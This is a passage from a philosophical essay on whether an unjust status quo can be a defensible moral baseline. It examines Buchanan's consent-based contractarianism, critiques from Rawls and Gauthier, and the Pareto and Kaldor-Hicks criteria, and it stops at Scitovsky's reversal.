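# Can an unjust status quo be a defensible moral baseline?

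## What a moral baseline is, and four jobs the status quo can do

In ethics and political philosophy, a baseline is a reference state against which people judge changes, gains, losses or harms. Calling something a loss therefore presupposes a baseline. Immerman, in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, calls the baseline a contrast case. On many accounts of harm, an action harms people if it leaves them worse off than they are in that case.

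The status quo is who holds what at a given time, under which rules and with which shared expectations. It is a very common baseline, probably because it is the easiest to identify. For example, anyone can look up who owns a piece of land in a land register without a theory of justice. The registered land may have been stolen, but many moral and political arguments still start from current ownership, so that anyone who wants a change has to justify it and anyone who loses by the change has a grievance.

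Conservatism is the political outlook people most associate with this way of arguing. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher defines it as deference toward the status quo combined with mistrust of major change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conservatism* describes a tradition that distrusts abstract blueprints and revolution but welcomes gradual reform. It quotes Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century statesman whom most conservatives claim as their founder, as saying that a state with no means of change has no means of conserving itself. The liberal James Mill, father of John Stuart Mill, accused Burke of admiring things merely because they existed. Few conservatives would accept that description of their view, and the interesting defences of the status quo all appeal to something more than its existence.

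### Four things the words can name

"Status quo" most often means who holds what at a given moment. In *The Partial Constitution* (1993), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein attacked what he called status quo neutrality, the habit of treating government as neutral when it leaves holdings alone and as partisan when it disturbs them. By holdings he meant property, income, legal entitlements, natural talents and even preferences.

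"Status quo" can also mean a trajectory, what will happen if nobody intervenes. Immerman describes a patient whose disease makes him feel steadily worse and whose treatment slows the decline without stopping it. He is worse off than he was before the treatment but better off than he would have been without it. Similarly, a minister who trims pensions because the fund will run out in ten years changes the current state of affairs but may still improve on the trajectory. "Preserve the status quo" can mean either keeping things as they are or leaving them on their trajectory, and in a declining fishery nobody can do both.

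Economists of politics often use "status quo" to mean a set of rules. In *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, a chapter of *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), James Buchanan argues that people have an economic reason to adhere to the existing rules that define the status quo. These rules can stay the same while people's holdings change, as in a weekly lottery. A new inheritance tax changes the rules, but it doesn't change anyone's holdings until someone dies.

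The status quo also creates shared expectations. An employer who has paid a discretionary Christmas bonus for thirty years breaks no contract by stopping, but the staff will still feel robbed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces a harder version of this problem to the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. When people build their lives around an unfair practice, a reform that makes it fairer will disappoint some who relied on it in good faith. Joel Feinberg, who named the problem Sidgwick's paradox, thought that any decision in such a case would be unfair to somebody.

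Writers can easily slip between these senses. In *Of Gnarled Pegs and Round Holes*, a 1994 review of Sunstein's book, Bennett complained that Sunstein used "status quo" for property holdings in one place and for widely held beliefs about men and women in another, until the term covered little more than opinions Sunstein disagreed with. The complaint applies well beyond that book. For instance, a good argument for keeping the rules of property stable does not by itself justify leaving every holding with its current holder. The rules of property in most countries require people to return stolen goods, so in a case of theft, following the rules means changing the snapshot of who holds what.

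### Unjust in origin, unjust in present working

An arrangement can be unjust because of how it came about or because of how it operates now. Buchanan (2004) draws a similar distinction in *The Status of the Status Quo*, treating the definition, emergence and value of the status quo as separate questions.

A status quo can be unjust in its origin or in how it works now. An estate that an ancestor seized at sword point is unjust in origin, even if present law treats every buyer and seller alike. A pension rule that happens to shut out part-time workers, most of them women, is unjust in how it works now, even if a parliament passed it after a fair debate. The two kinds of injustice often go together. Politicians in Immanuel Kant's day said that one must take people as they are, and Kant answered that "as they are" ought to read "as we have made them by unjust coercion".

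The distinction matters because the two complaints call for different remedies. A wrong of origin points toward restitution, which means returning to the victims or their heirs what was wrongfully taken. An unjust rule calls for a new rule, since restitution will not help for long if the old rule keeps producing the same result. One can also ask whether a seizure two centuries ago still matters as much today, whereas the pension rule does new harm every month.

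People may also disagree about whether an injustice exists. *Anti-discrimination law in baseline hell* (2020), a post on the law blog Balkinization, uses "Baseline Hell" for situations in which people disagree so deeply about the norms of property that they can describe any change to the status quo in opposite ways. The post concerns religious exemptions from anti-discrimination law, and it accepts those exemptions but rejects a rationale for them based on harm. For example, a law might require a baker to serve customers he used to refuse. The law takes away a freedom if the baseline is his previous practice, but only stops him from wronging people if the baseline is a right to equal service.

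In such disputes, the status quo has an obvious appeal as a provisional baseline while the argument continues. That appeal rests on uncertainty, so it does not extend to arrangements that everyone involved knows to be unjust. Those are the hard cases for defenders of the status quo, and it is worth checking whether a defence depends on the unstated assumption that the injustice is disputed.

### The four jobs

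People use the status quo in at least four ways. This classification was made for this question, though several writers have drawn some of the same distinctions.

The status quo can be a point of departure, the place where any change must in fact begin. A driver who has taken the wrong road must start from where the car is now. Buchanan's remark that "we start from here" makes, on its face, the same point. The point is close to trivial, and even Karl Marx, a critic of existing arrangements, held that people make their history under circumstances they did not choose. The starting point determines which destinations are easy or hard to reach, but not whether one should have been there or ought to be allowed to stay.

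The other three jobs need argument. As a default, the status quo stays in force until someone has made the case for change. A tennis club, for example, keeps its opening hours until the members vote for new ones. How much support a change needs depends on the voting rule. Munger and Vanberg (2021), in *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo*, work through an example with five voters and a two-thirds requirement. In the club's case, if three members want new hours and two want the old, the old hours stay, because three out of five falls short of two thirds. If three want the old hours and two want new ones, the old hours also stay, so a three-to-two majority can keep the old hours but cannot change them.

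Sunstein rejected even this role for the status quo. He wrote that government needs reasons for leaving things as they are just as it needs reasons for changing them. Bennett doubted that Sunstein could keep to this, because he argued for vigorous regulation of broadcasters but only mild regulation of newspapers. Bennett could explain the difference only by some respect for Americans' existing regulatory habits. Perhaps nobody manages without defaults. That would show that some default is useful, but not that an unjust arrangement deserves to be one.

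The status quo can serve as a zero point, the level from which people count gains, losses and harms. *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1986) reports telephone surveys about prices and wages. One question described a hardware store that had been selling snow shovels for $15 and raised the price to $20 the morning after a snowstorm. According to McGraw Hill's *Ethical dilemmas*, 82% of respondents called this unfair. The usual price was the zero point, so the extra $5 was a loss to the customer. Kahneman and colleagues found that people also applied a zero point to firms, accepting a price rise when it protected a firm's threatened profits. Respondents weren't told whether $15 had been a fair price, and the surveys don't settle which zero point people should use.

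Finally, the status quo can be a disagreement point, the state that holds if the parties fail to agree, which gives each of them a veto over leaving it. For example, two flatmates have a rota under which Ann cleans three weeks in four, and she proposes an even split. If they cannot agree, the rota stands, so Ben can refuse or demand something in return. Bargainers may be even less willing to compromise when they know that today's deal will be tomorrow's fallback. In the model in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* (2016), preferences shift over time and each agreement becomes the next status quo. The players disagree more often than they would if the fallback came from outside the bargaining, and under some conditions they reach complete gridlock.

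A default and a disagreement point both keep the old arrangement in place until someone is persuaded to change it, but they differ in who that is. Changing a default requires only that a judge or a sufficient majority accept the case for change, whatever the present holder thinks, while changing a disagreement point requires the holder's agreement. Tilley and Munger (2025), in *Status quo*, an encyclopedia entry on public choice (the economic study of politics), list two roles for the status quo: it binds people without their continual consent, and it is the point of comparison that can be changed only by unanimity or some level of consent fixed by the constitution. The second role combines a comparison with a veto, and one can accept the comparison while rejecting the veto.

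### Two families and 110 acres

An example helps distinguish the four jobs. Family A holds 100 acres. Two generations ago it took 60 of them by force from family B, which now holds 10. Both families held their land justly before the seizure, and today's land law treats them alike, so the injustice lies in how A got the 60 acres. Everyone knows and accepts these facts. An entitlement baseline sets the zero point at what people ought to hold rather than what they do hold. If nothing since the seizure has changed what the families are owed, that baseline is 40 acres for A and 70 for B.

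| Acres | Family A | Family B |
|---|---|---|
| Holdings today | 100 | 10 |
| Entitlement baseline | 40 | 70 |
| Change if A returns the land, counted from today | −60 | +60 |
| Position today, counted from entitlement | +60 | −60 |
| Position after the return, counted from entitlement | 0 | 0 |

A loses 60 acres relative to the status quo if it gives the land back, and it can ask why it should bear such a loss. Relative to the entitlement baseline, A loses nothing that was its own, and B is 60 acres short today. If A hands over only 30 acres as a compromise, B has gained 30 acres from the status quo but is still 30 short of its entitlement. An observer who starts from the status quo would then expect B to thank A, while one who starts from entitlement would expect A to return the rest of the land.

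The remaining jobs each affect B differently. If the status quo is the point of departure, the only consequence for B is that the fences are where they are and someone will have to move them. If it is the default, B must make a case before anything changes, and in this example B has an excellent one. If it is the disagreement point, the strength of B's case doesn't matter. A may offer to sell the 60 acres at the market price, and B may accept because it wants the land badly enough. Both will then be better off than they were, even though B will have paid for land that its grandparents never sold.

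The entitlement baseline has a weakness too. It depends on a judgment about what people ought to hold, and people disagree about that outside simple examples. Munger and Vanberg argue that critics of the status quo must supply a "measuring stick" for judging both existing arrangements and proposed changes. Bennett similarly complained that Sunstein's appeal to public reason gave no clear way to tell which property claims should survive it. This difficulty is most serious where entitlements are obscure, and in the case of the 60 acres they are fairly clear.

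The question is which of these jobs, if any, an unjust status quo may do, and how much weight it may carry in each. Each job can carry more or less weight. A default can simply break ties, or it can stand unless nearly everyone agrees to change it. Losses measured from today's holdings can count fully, a little, or only when they would leave someone destitute.

Defenders of the status quo have four main arguments. The first is that change by consent imposes nobody's values on anyone else. The second, the oldest in the conservative tradition, is that inherited institutions contain practical knowledge that no reformer could write down. The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen added a third, that existing valuable things deserve keeping for their own sake, even when something better could replace them. Fourth, many people, including Sunstein in his defense of private property, have argued that stability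 lets people plan and keeps them from depending on the whim of the state. The entrenchment objection applies to all four. If today's holdings set the terms for correcting a wrong, those who gained from the wrong gain from it again, and the more they took, the more compensation they can demand for their consent.

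## Consent: Buchanan's argument that change must start from existing rights

A person can accept the defence from consent without thinking the status quo is any good, as its best-known proponent, James Buchanan, did. Buchanan was an American economist who won the 1986 Nobel prize for treating politics as a kind of exchange. In "Beyond Pragmatism", the last chapter of *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), he called for a constitutional revolution in the United States. But he wanted a revolution that everybody could agree to, including those who benefited from the old order, and his reasons apply to unjust orders as much as to just ones.

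### The argument

Buchanan gives his reasons for starting from existing rights in *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*. The first is that only one set of rights is in force at any moment, though many are conceivable. If the state is to protect anyone's rights now, he argues, it has to protect those. A reformer who thinks the land register should be different is comparing a real register with an imaginary one.

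Buchanan's next premise is that there is no standard of legitimacy independent of agreement. He thought that values come only from individuals and that there is no truth for politics to discover. Georg Vanberg (2021), in *A Square Peg in a Round Hole*, explains why this leads to a requirement of unanimity. When two people trade freely, an onlooker can infer that both expect to gain, without judging what they ought to want. The political equivalent of a free trade is a change that everybody accepts. If somebody objects, the onlooker has to weigh the objector's loss against other people's gains, and Buchanan thought he could do this only by applying his own values.

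Buchanan also asked who is supposed to impose a change that lacks agreement, and where they got the authority. He thought reformers rarely faced this question and mostly wrote as if they were advising a benevolent despot.

Buchanan concluded that changes to basic rights need the agreement of everyone, or nearly everyone, and that people should evaluate the status quo "as if it were legitimate contractually", whatever its history. He knew that there had never been a founding contract, and that governments and private people had repeatedly broken whatever implicit terms there were. In his view, this history doesn't change which rights people have now.

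Buchanan meant the "as if" as a test, and he accepted that an existing order could fail it. But he thought failure didn't entitle anyone to impose a correction, because coercion would be one more violation of the implied contract. The parties have to renegotiate, and the people who hold the objectionable rights can veto any change.

The uniqueness of the status quo makes it the starting point for any change, which nobody disputes, but doesn't also make it the disagreement point. For that, Buchanan relies partly on a definition. If someone can change a "basic right" without the holder's agreement, he says, then it was neither basic nor a right. That may be true, but it helps family A only if its claim to the 60 acres it seized is a basic right, which the two families dispute.

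Buchanan's account of what a right is causes more trouble. He defines the status quo as a set of shared expectations about how people will behave. In *Exchanges with and without the sword*, the political economist John Meadowcroft (2023) quotes Buchanan's example of a man who loses his wallet to a thief in Central Park. Buchanan calls this genuine coercion, because the victim, the thief and everyone else recognise the wallet as the victim's. By this definition, the wallet still belongs to the victim under the status quo, even though the thief has it. Family A's land differs from the wallet only if people have stopped expecting A to give it back.

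Buchanan later gave some weight to whether people accept an arrangement. An essay from the American Institute for Economic Research quotes him as saying that acceptance, as opposed to "continuing contestability", is evidence that nobody should ignore. This is more plausible than counting an arrangement's mere existence in its favour. But acceptance is weak evidence when the losers have no way to contest anything, and a rule that rewards acceptance gives the winners a reason to keep the losers quiet.

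### Where the hope of agreement comes from

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued that people choosing a constitution would unanimously reject unanimity for everyday politics, because decisions would take too much time and effort. They thought people could agree on the constitution because its rules last a long time and nobody can be sure how a rule will affect him in thirty years. Someone who may end up as either a borrower or a lender has a reason to want a bankruptcy law that is fair to both. Buchanan called this condition a veil of uncertainty.

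A slaveholder choosing a constitution knows that the slave code favors him. Buchanan and Tullock recognized this problem and, as Meadowcroft notes, wrote that their analysis had little relevance for a society sharply divided into classes or into racial, religious or ethnic groups. Many of the worst status quos fit that description, so the most attractive reason for expecting unanimity, people's uncertainty about their own future positions, is missing in the cases that matter most here.

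*The Limits of Liberty* was partly an attempt to do without the veil. Buchanan asked what people would agree to if they knew they were unequal and considered only their own interests.

### Renegotiation expectations

His answer depends on what he calls renegotiation expectations, the range of terms a person could reasonably expect if everyone bargained over the whole social contract again today, with anarchy as the alternative to a deal. People whose present position falls within that range will tend to comply with the existing rules, even though they never formally agreed to them. Those whose position falls well below it will be more inclined to break the rules.

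Buchanan illustrates the point with two generations. The fathers make a contract and mostly honour it, so that 0.001 per cent of behaviour violates agreed rights. The sons inherit their fathers' positions but have made no promise, and some of them could expect better terms in a new bargain. Violations rise to 0.01 per cent with the same spending on police. The community can then pay for more enforcement, which Buchanan thought democracies would find hard to keep up, or renegotiate the contract.

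Buchanan gives an example of renegotiation between two people, A and B, whose shares he measures in units of consumption. In anarchy, A ends up with 10 units and B with 2, after each has spent effort on defence and on raiding the other. They agree to disarm, and each gains 5 units. Later, the balance of strength seems to shift, and A comes to believe that a return to anarchy would leave them with equal amounts.

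| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Anarchy at the start | 10 | 2 |
| First contract | 15 | 7 |
| Anarchy as A now imagines it | 6 | 6 |
| Revised contract | 13 | 9 |

Under the first contract, B is now only 1 unit better off than he would be in anarchy, while A is 9 units better off. B has little to lose by breaking the contract, and A knows it. A may therefore accept the revised contract and give up 2 units to make the rest safe. Suppose that A cares only about his average outcome and that the revised contract would remove all danger of collapse. He then does better with a certain 13 units than with 15 units if the first contract holds and 6 if it collapses, provided he puts the chance of collapse above two in nine, or about 22 per cent. He only has to concede enough to keep B in the contract, so he doesn't have to go as far as 11 units each, which is what the two would get if they split the gains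 from order equally.

In larger groups one angry person can't overturn the order, so Buchanan adds a third member, C, and a state that enforces the contract. A, B and C start at 10:2:2 and get 15:7:7 under the contract, but A later thinks that anarchy would give 6:6:6. As long as A trusts the state to punish violators, he concedes nothing, however much stronger B and C have become. He starts to bargain when he suspects that the state is becoming less willing to enforce the old terms.

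### Reform follows power

These examples leave out how A came to be ahead. Suppose A got his original lead by robbing B, and that anarchy would still give 10:2. Then the 15:7 contract is safe and A has no reason to give up anything. Now suppose A worked honestly for his lead and B has since grown strong. Here A gives up 2 units. The concession depends on B's present strength, not on what B is owed. Being wronged may even make a concession less likely, since wrongs that strip victims of land, arms and education also strip them of the power to force a new bargain.

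Buchanan said that he was trying to derive social order from self-interest without relying on anybody's sense of justice. He accepted that people who control the government may think their advantages are invulnerable, and that a sufficiently determined government can maintain almost any set of rights. The state then becomes the enforcing agent of the favoured group. He warned this group that enforcement gets harder as rights drift further from what people could expect in a new bargain, and that revolution may follow. That warning gives the group a reason to renegotiate only if it thinks its position is at risk.

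Buchanan suspected that some heirs to great fortunes seemed more interested in justice than other people did because they feared what they might lose in a renegotiation. A person's skills would keep much of their value, but inherited land or shares might not, so heirs have more reason to offer concessions early. He gave no figures for this, and plenty of heirs have fought reform to the end.

*Beyond Pragmatism* gives a more hopeful example. A rich man owns an asset that yields $100,000 a year, and the state taxes away half. A poor man earns $5,000. The state spends the $50,000 on projects worth $10,000 to the rich man and $20,000 to the poor man, so their real incomes are $60,000 and $25,000. The rich man then offers the poor man a third of the asset in return for abolishing the tax and the projects. This leaves the rich man with $66,667 and the poor man with $38,333. Both gain, and the poor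 man gains twice as much as the rich man.

The gains add up to $20,000, the amount the state was wasting. If the projects had been worth the $50,000 they cost, no such deal could have made both men better off. The poor man also had bargaining power, because as a voter he could help to keep the tax in place. Without a vote, he would have had nothing to offer the rich man in exchange for a share of the money. The example shows that consensual redistribution is possible when there is waste to divide and the poor have some political power, but it offers little to people whose complaint is that they have no vote.

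Someone also has to propose such deals, and self-interest gives few people a reason to do so. Viktor Vanberg (2026), in *Political Economy with a Normative Purpose*, describes how Buchanan came to see this problem. Rules that benefit everyone are a public good, so each citizen is better off leaving others to design them. In 1975 Buchanan had tried to do without a shared moral norm, but he ended up needing one to get the bargaining started. By the 1980s he was appealing to citizens' ethical duty to take part in constitutional debate.

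### The default and the voting rule

Buchanan's position is conservative both because he treats the status quo as the default and because he requires unanimity for leaving it. Critics often attack these two claims together, but someone could accept one without the other.

Suppose a court told families A and B to negotiate over the 60 acres, and announced that the land would go back to B if they hadn't reached a deal by New Year. Any deal would still need both signatures, but now A would have to pay B to keep the land, whereas under Buchanan's scheme B has to pay A to get it back. The unanimity requirement protects whichever family would hold the land if they failed to agree. An appeal to agreement is therefore incomplete without an account of what happens if the parties don't agree.

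The village could also keep today's fences as the default and let a simple majority move them. The status quo would then have hardly any advantage beyond winning ties. A theorem by the mathematician Kenneth May makes precise how much advantage a voting rule gives to the status quo, and *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo* uses it to state the critics' case.

May considered three properties that a rule for voting between two options might have. A rule is neutral if it treats the options alike, so that when every voter switches sides, the result switches too. It is anonymous if it treats the voters alike, so that only the number of votes matters, not who cast them. It is positively responsive if one extra supporter is enough to break a tie. May proved that simple majority rule is the only rule with all three properties.

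A two-thirds rule is anonymous but not neutral, as the tennis club with five members illustrated. Its asymmetry grows with the majority required:

| Rule, with five voters | Votes needed to change | Votes enough to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 3 | 3 |
| Two-thirds | 4 | 2 |
| Unanimity | 5 | 1 |

Munger and Vanberg distinguish two complaints about rules like these. The first, that they treat options unequally, is plainly true. The second, that they treat people unequally, needs more argument because each person still has one vote. Critics argue that a rule favouring the status quo favours voters who like the status quo over those who don't. If the status quo is unjust, the people who like it will usually include those who gained from the injustice.

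Supermajority rules also protect minorities whose existing rights are just, such as a small church that a majority would like to close, and this protection is a strong reason for having them. But they protect the slaveholding minority in the same way. Distinguishing the church from the slaveholders requires a judgment about which existing rights are worth protecting, and Buchanan didn't want to rely on such judgments.

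### The slave contract

Slavery is the hardest case for Buchanan's theory, and he repeatedly raised it himself. In *The Limits of Liberty* he imagines a state of nature in which some people are strong enough to kill others. The strong might then offer something like a slave contract, letting the weak live in exchange for what they produce. Both save the effort of fighting, so both are better off than in anarchy. Buchanan conceded that this was a "somewhat tortuous interpretation" of slavery, but he wanted a framework that could cover every institution.

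Buchanan said that slavery self-evidently violated elementary norms of fairness, and he denied that it was voluntary. But he thought it differed less than people suppose from other arrangements without a practical way out. Citizens in a majoritarian democracy can't escape taxation either, he wrote, and in that sense they are all "slaves without masters". The comparison leaves out a lot, including that taxpayers have votes and can usually emigrate.

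On Buchanan's account, slavery could arise by contract. If the contract gave masters rights over slaves, and changing rights requires the consent of those who hold them, then abolition requires the masters' consent. Buchanan never drew this conclusion or discussed abolition as a test of his theory, but Meadowcroft, following several earlier critics, argues that he was committed to it. Buchanan had allowed in 1959 that reformers could disregard unreasonable people, but he meant people who block a change that does them no harm, and abolition would harm masters by taking away their slaves. Masters might sell their consent. Parliament did pay Britain's slaveholders in the 1830s, but a real veto would have let them refuse the money and keep their slaves.

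The contract theorist David Gauthier raised an objection in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He accepted that slavery can be described as better for both sides than some alternative. But slaves would leave if their masters removed the chains and guards, so their agreement counts for little. Gauthier's objection concerned the stability of the bargain as well as its fairness, since someone who accepts terms only because of the chains has no reason to keep to them once the chains are gone.

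Buchanan replied in 1988 that one can call a situation coercive only by comparing it with a feasible alternative. He argued that the slave had no such alternative because he couldn't have lived independently. Even if the slave could have done so had the master not captured him, Buchanan said, "hardheaded analysis" must conclude that independence wasn't feasible, given the presence of the potential master, and so couldn't serve as a benchmark for measuring coercion.

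This reply is badly mistaken because it treats the master's threat as a natural obstacle, like a flooded river, when the threat is what the slave is complaining about. On Buchanan's reasoning, the more completely a coercer removes his victim's alternatives, the less he counts as coercing him. This is also hard to reconcile with the wallet example. The man in Central Park had no feasible way of keeping his wallet once the thief turned up, yet Buchanan considered this coercion. He would explain that people already recognised the man's right to the wallet, whereas in the state of nature nobody has yet recognised any rights. But then whether putting someone in chains is coercion depends on whether the captor's society has recognised that person's rights.

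### A right of exit

Meadowcroft would repair Buchanan's argument by adding a right of exit, an idea he takes from the political philosophers Chandran Kukathas and Robert Nozick. People should be free to leave arrangements they find intolerable, even if the other parties object. This requires distinguishing exchanges that people would stay in if they were free to leave from those that last only because of force. Slaves could leave without their masters' consent, but no one would gain a general licence to rearrange other people's rights.

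Liberty Matters' *Buchanan's Communitarian Contractarianism* (2015) distinguishes individual unanimity, under which any number of people who agree on something may go ahead, from collective unanimity, under which every legitimate action needs the authorisation of the whole body politic. Buchanan and Tullock started, at least implicitly, from the collective kind. On that reading, slaves who want to leave need everyone's permission, including their masters'. A right of exit puts only the act of leaving under individual unanimity, so the slaves' own decision to leave is enough.

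Buchanan would probably have objected that a right that exists before any agreement imposes outside values on the parties. He made a similar complaint about Nozick, who he thought assumed rights without explaining where they came from. Meadowcroft tries to answer this objection by deriving the right to exit from Buchanan's own view of human nature. Buchanan thought that people, unlike dogs, could choose what to become, and he pointed out that strangers respect one another's place in a supermarket queue without a formal contract. Meadowcroft concludes that putting someone in chains is a violation whatever their formal rights are.

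Buchanan is right that people should be free to leave, but his argument for this is shaky. The fact that people can imagine a different life for themselves doesn't give others a duty to let them go unless we add a moral premise. Buchanan did hold such a premise, since he thought each person should count equally, as one. But if he uses it to overrule slaveholders, he is relying on a standard that doesn't depend on everyone's agreement, and he needs a reason to apply it only to the freedom to leave.

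Exit also leaves a lot of injustice in place. It deals with the worst case, which is a real gain, but the distribution of everything other than persons can stay as it was. Family B has always been free to leave the valley, and if it goes, family A keeps the 60 acres. A freed slave with no land or savings may have to go back to the old master and work for whatever he offers, and this time the exchange would pass the test. Meadowcroft leaves open whether anyone has to admit people who leave or rescue those who can't.

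### Who owes a measuring stick?

Buchanan had argued with the economist Warren Samuels about whether to privilege the status quo. They first disagreed about an old Virginia law that required owners of red cedars to cut them down when the trees threatened nearby apple orchards with disease. Samuels thought that governments can't avoid choosing whose interests to protect, so leaving the cedars standing would have been a choice to sacrifice the apples. Buchanan wanted to look for terms that both groups of owners could accept.

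In letters he and Samuels published in 1975, Buchanan wrote that he defended the status quo because he was unwilling to discuss changes other than contractual ones. He could dream up his own reforms and imagine God imposing them, as he thought most social scientists did all the time. But he asked what gave him or Samuels the standing to impose their private values on anyone else, when each person's values ought to count for as much as any other's.

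Munger and Vanberg make a more careful version of this reply when they demand a measuring stick from critics. They argue that showing Buchanan's rule favours what exists isn't enough, because critics also have to defend their own standard to people who reject it. Still, two well-known philosophers did offer a standard.

John Rawls had objected to Buchanan's kind of bargaining in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), four years before *The Limits of Liberty*. "To each according to his threat advantage", he wrote, is not a conception of justice. He thought principles of justice are meant to replace appeals to force and cunning, and a bargain in which each side gets what its threats can extract is an indirect appeal to force. In the 13:9 contract, for example, B gets 2 extra units because of his new ability to do damage. Rawls proposed instead that people choose principles from behind a veil of ignorance,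 where nobody knows his own position and so nobody can make threats.

Buchanan admired Rawls's book and thought its revival of contract theory highly encouraging. But he complained that Rawls had made people equal by assumption and never explained how actual, unequal people could get there from the status quo. That is a fair complaint about a theory of transition, but it doesn't answer the objection, because Rawls could grant that change must start from the status quo and still deny that the terms people can extract from one another under it are just.

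Gauthier stayed closer to Buchanan. He too thought of morality as a bargain among self-interested people, but he put a condition, the proviso, on the starting point. Roughly, nobody may better his position by interacting with others in a way that makes them worse off than they'd be without him. So before the bargaining begins, the proviso removes whatever people gained by preying on one another.

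The two starting points can give different results from the same facts. Suppose A would produce 8 units and B 6 if each left the other alone. Buchanan starts from anarchy, where A's raids have changed the split to 10:2, and a contract that adds 5 units to each gives 15:7. Gauthier starts from 8:6. The contract still produces 22 units, 8 more than this baseline, and splitting those 8 equally gives 12:10. A gets 3 more units under Buchanan's contract because he was able to rob B. In the valley, the proviso would likewise cancel the seizure, so the two families would bargain from the entitlement baseline.

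The proviso requires somebody to estimate how people would have fared without one another, which is manageable for a recent theft of 60 acres but close to hopeless for two peoples who have shared a country for three hundred years. It also does nothing for those who start out weak through bad luck rather than predation. Rawls would say it lets too much natural inequality into the bargain, and Buchanan would say it brings in an outside value.

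So the critics do have standards for judging the status quo, but they disagree about them. Munger and Vanberg could fairly take this as support for their scepticism. But the critics disagree much more about some questions than others. Rawls and Gauthier would draw the line between fair and unfair incomes quite differently, yet neither would start a bargain from a master's coercion of his slaves. A standard can rule out slavery even if it is too imprecise to settle tax rates.

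Buchanan also needs to justify a moral standard, because requiring unanimous consent to change the status quo is itself one. Anyone who uses it accepts that no one should impose values on anyone else, which is a moral claim, and also that enforcing existing rights doesn't count as imposing. Samuels was right to press on this. A sheriff who returns a runaway slave to a plantation is imposing on someone who didn't consent. Buchanan asked who would do the imposing if rights were changed without consent. The same question applies to keeping existing rights, and in an unjust order someone is usually already imposing them.

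Munger and Vanberg suggest a milder reading, in which Buchanan may have treated unanimous agreement as sufficient for legitimate change but not necessary. Economists study exchange, so they look for deals that everyone would sign, and other kinds of change fall outside their subject. On this reading, Buchanan's programme is a search for reforms that make nobody worse off, with the losers actually compensated, as the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell had proposed for taxation in 1896. The programme is useful, and it gives reformers a good reason to look for a deal before they use force. But if consent isn't necessary, the holders of unjust rights have no veto, and the theory doesn't settle whether to act without their agreement.

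## The Pareto criterion, compensation tests and the claim to neutrality

Buchanan asked for everyone's agreement partly because he saw no value-free way to weigh one person's loss against another's gain. Welfare economists, who study how policies affect people's well-being, had the same worry and devised tests that seemed to avoid the problem. Most of these tests don't require anyone's agreement. But they all measure gains and losses from what people hold at the time, so their claim to neutrality depends on whether that starting point is neutral.

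### Pareto improvements

The simplest test is named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. One state of affairs is a Pareto improvement on another if everyone finds it at least as good and at least one person finds it better. A state is Pareto optimal if no feasible state is a Pareto improvement on it. Each person ranks the states for himself, so nobody has to decide whether Ann's pleasure outweighs Ben's. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng points out in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that this kind of analysis doesn't require comparisons between people, but questions about equality do.

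Amartya Sen wrote in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) that an economy can be Pareto optimal and still be "perfectly disgusting". Some people can live in luxury while others nearly starve, and the economy is still optimal so long as nobody can feed the hungry without cutting into the pleasures of the rich.

In the valley, A holds 100 acres, 60 of which it took from B, and B holds 10. Suppose that each family cares only about its own land and always wants more. Then every division of the 110 acres is Pareto optimal, whether it is 100 and 10, 40 and 70, or 110 and nothing. Giving back the 60 acres without payment can't be a Pareto improvement, because A ends up with less. B's claim to the land makes no difference, however strong it is, since the definition refers only to how well off people are before and after the change. An unpaid return could be a Pareto improvement only if A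 also cared about something besides land, such as easing its guilt or avoiding retaliation by B's relatives.

The result also depends on when the criterion is applied. Before the seizure, taking the land failed it because B would lose 60 acres, but once A had the land, giving it back also failed because A would lose them.

A long series of Pareto improvements cannot put things right either. The British economist John Hicks explained why in a footnote to *The Foundations of Welfare Economics* (1939). From any starting point, some optima are out of reach because getting there would make somebody worse off than at the start. Suppose the two families could drain a marsh and add 10 acres to the valley. From today's holdings, Pareto improvements can lead to divisions that give A between 100 and 110 acres and B between 10 and 20. Giving A 50 of the 120 acres and B 70 is just as optimal, but Pareto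 improvements can't lead there because no step may reduce A's holding.

### Could the winners pay the losers?

Almost every policy hurts someone, so economists who had only the Pareto criterion could say very little about policy. In the 1930s they argued about this using the 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, Britain's tariffs on imported grain, which made bread cheaper but hurt landowners. *Welfare Economics*, an article on Encyclopedia.com, reports that Roy Harrod argued in 1938 that economists could call the repeal a gain to the whole community only if they treated everyone affected as equal in some sense. Lionel Robbins had denied that economists were entitled to do that.

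In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor argued that an economist need only show that the rest of the community could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. Whether the landlords should actually receive any money was, he thought, a political question on which economists had no special authority. Hicks adopted the same test later that year. The test does not require comparing the landlord's pain with the labourer's pleasure, because it depends only on money or goods that could change hands.

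Hicks was uneasy about leaving compensation hypothetical. Reformers had usually paid nothing, he wrote, and so economic progress had "accumulated a roll of victims". But he didn't conclude that losers should always be compensated, because he thought that question of distribution had no generally acceptable answer. One possible reason for an economist not to want compensation in a particular case, he wrote, was that the losers didn't deserve much consideration, but he classed this as a non-economic ground. In the valley, B's whole case rests on this ground. Anyone who applies the test to returning the land has to count A's loss in full and leave it to others to ask whether A should have had the land.

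A fares differently under actual and hypothetical compensation. If winners must pay, B or the taxpayers have to buy A out, and a change that A would otherwise resist becomes a Pareto improvement. If they needn't pay, A has no veto and gets nothing, and today's holdings serve only as the starting point for measuring gains and losses. That helps B, but the same rule would let a government flood a poor village for a reservoir without compensating the villagers, as long as the city's water users could have done so. Most people would say that the villagers are owed compensation and A isn't, but the test doesn't distinguish between them.

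Requiring compensation every time would also be expensive. Schmitz and Zerbe (2008) note in *Scitovsky Reversals and Efficiency Criteria in Policy Analysis* that the cost of actually compensating people, including the cost of arranging the payments, can be large enough to spoil a highly desirable project. Hicks had similarly told economists to count any output lost because of the taxes that fund the payments.

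### Scitovsky's reversal

In 1941 the economist Tibor Scitovsky showed that a change and its reversal can both pass the compensation test. *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, an entry in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, presents his argument with two people, Adam and Eve.

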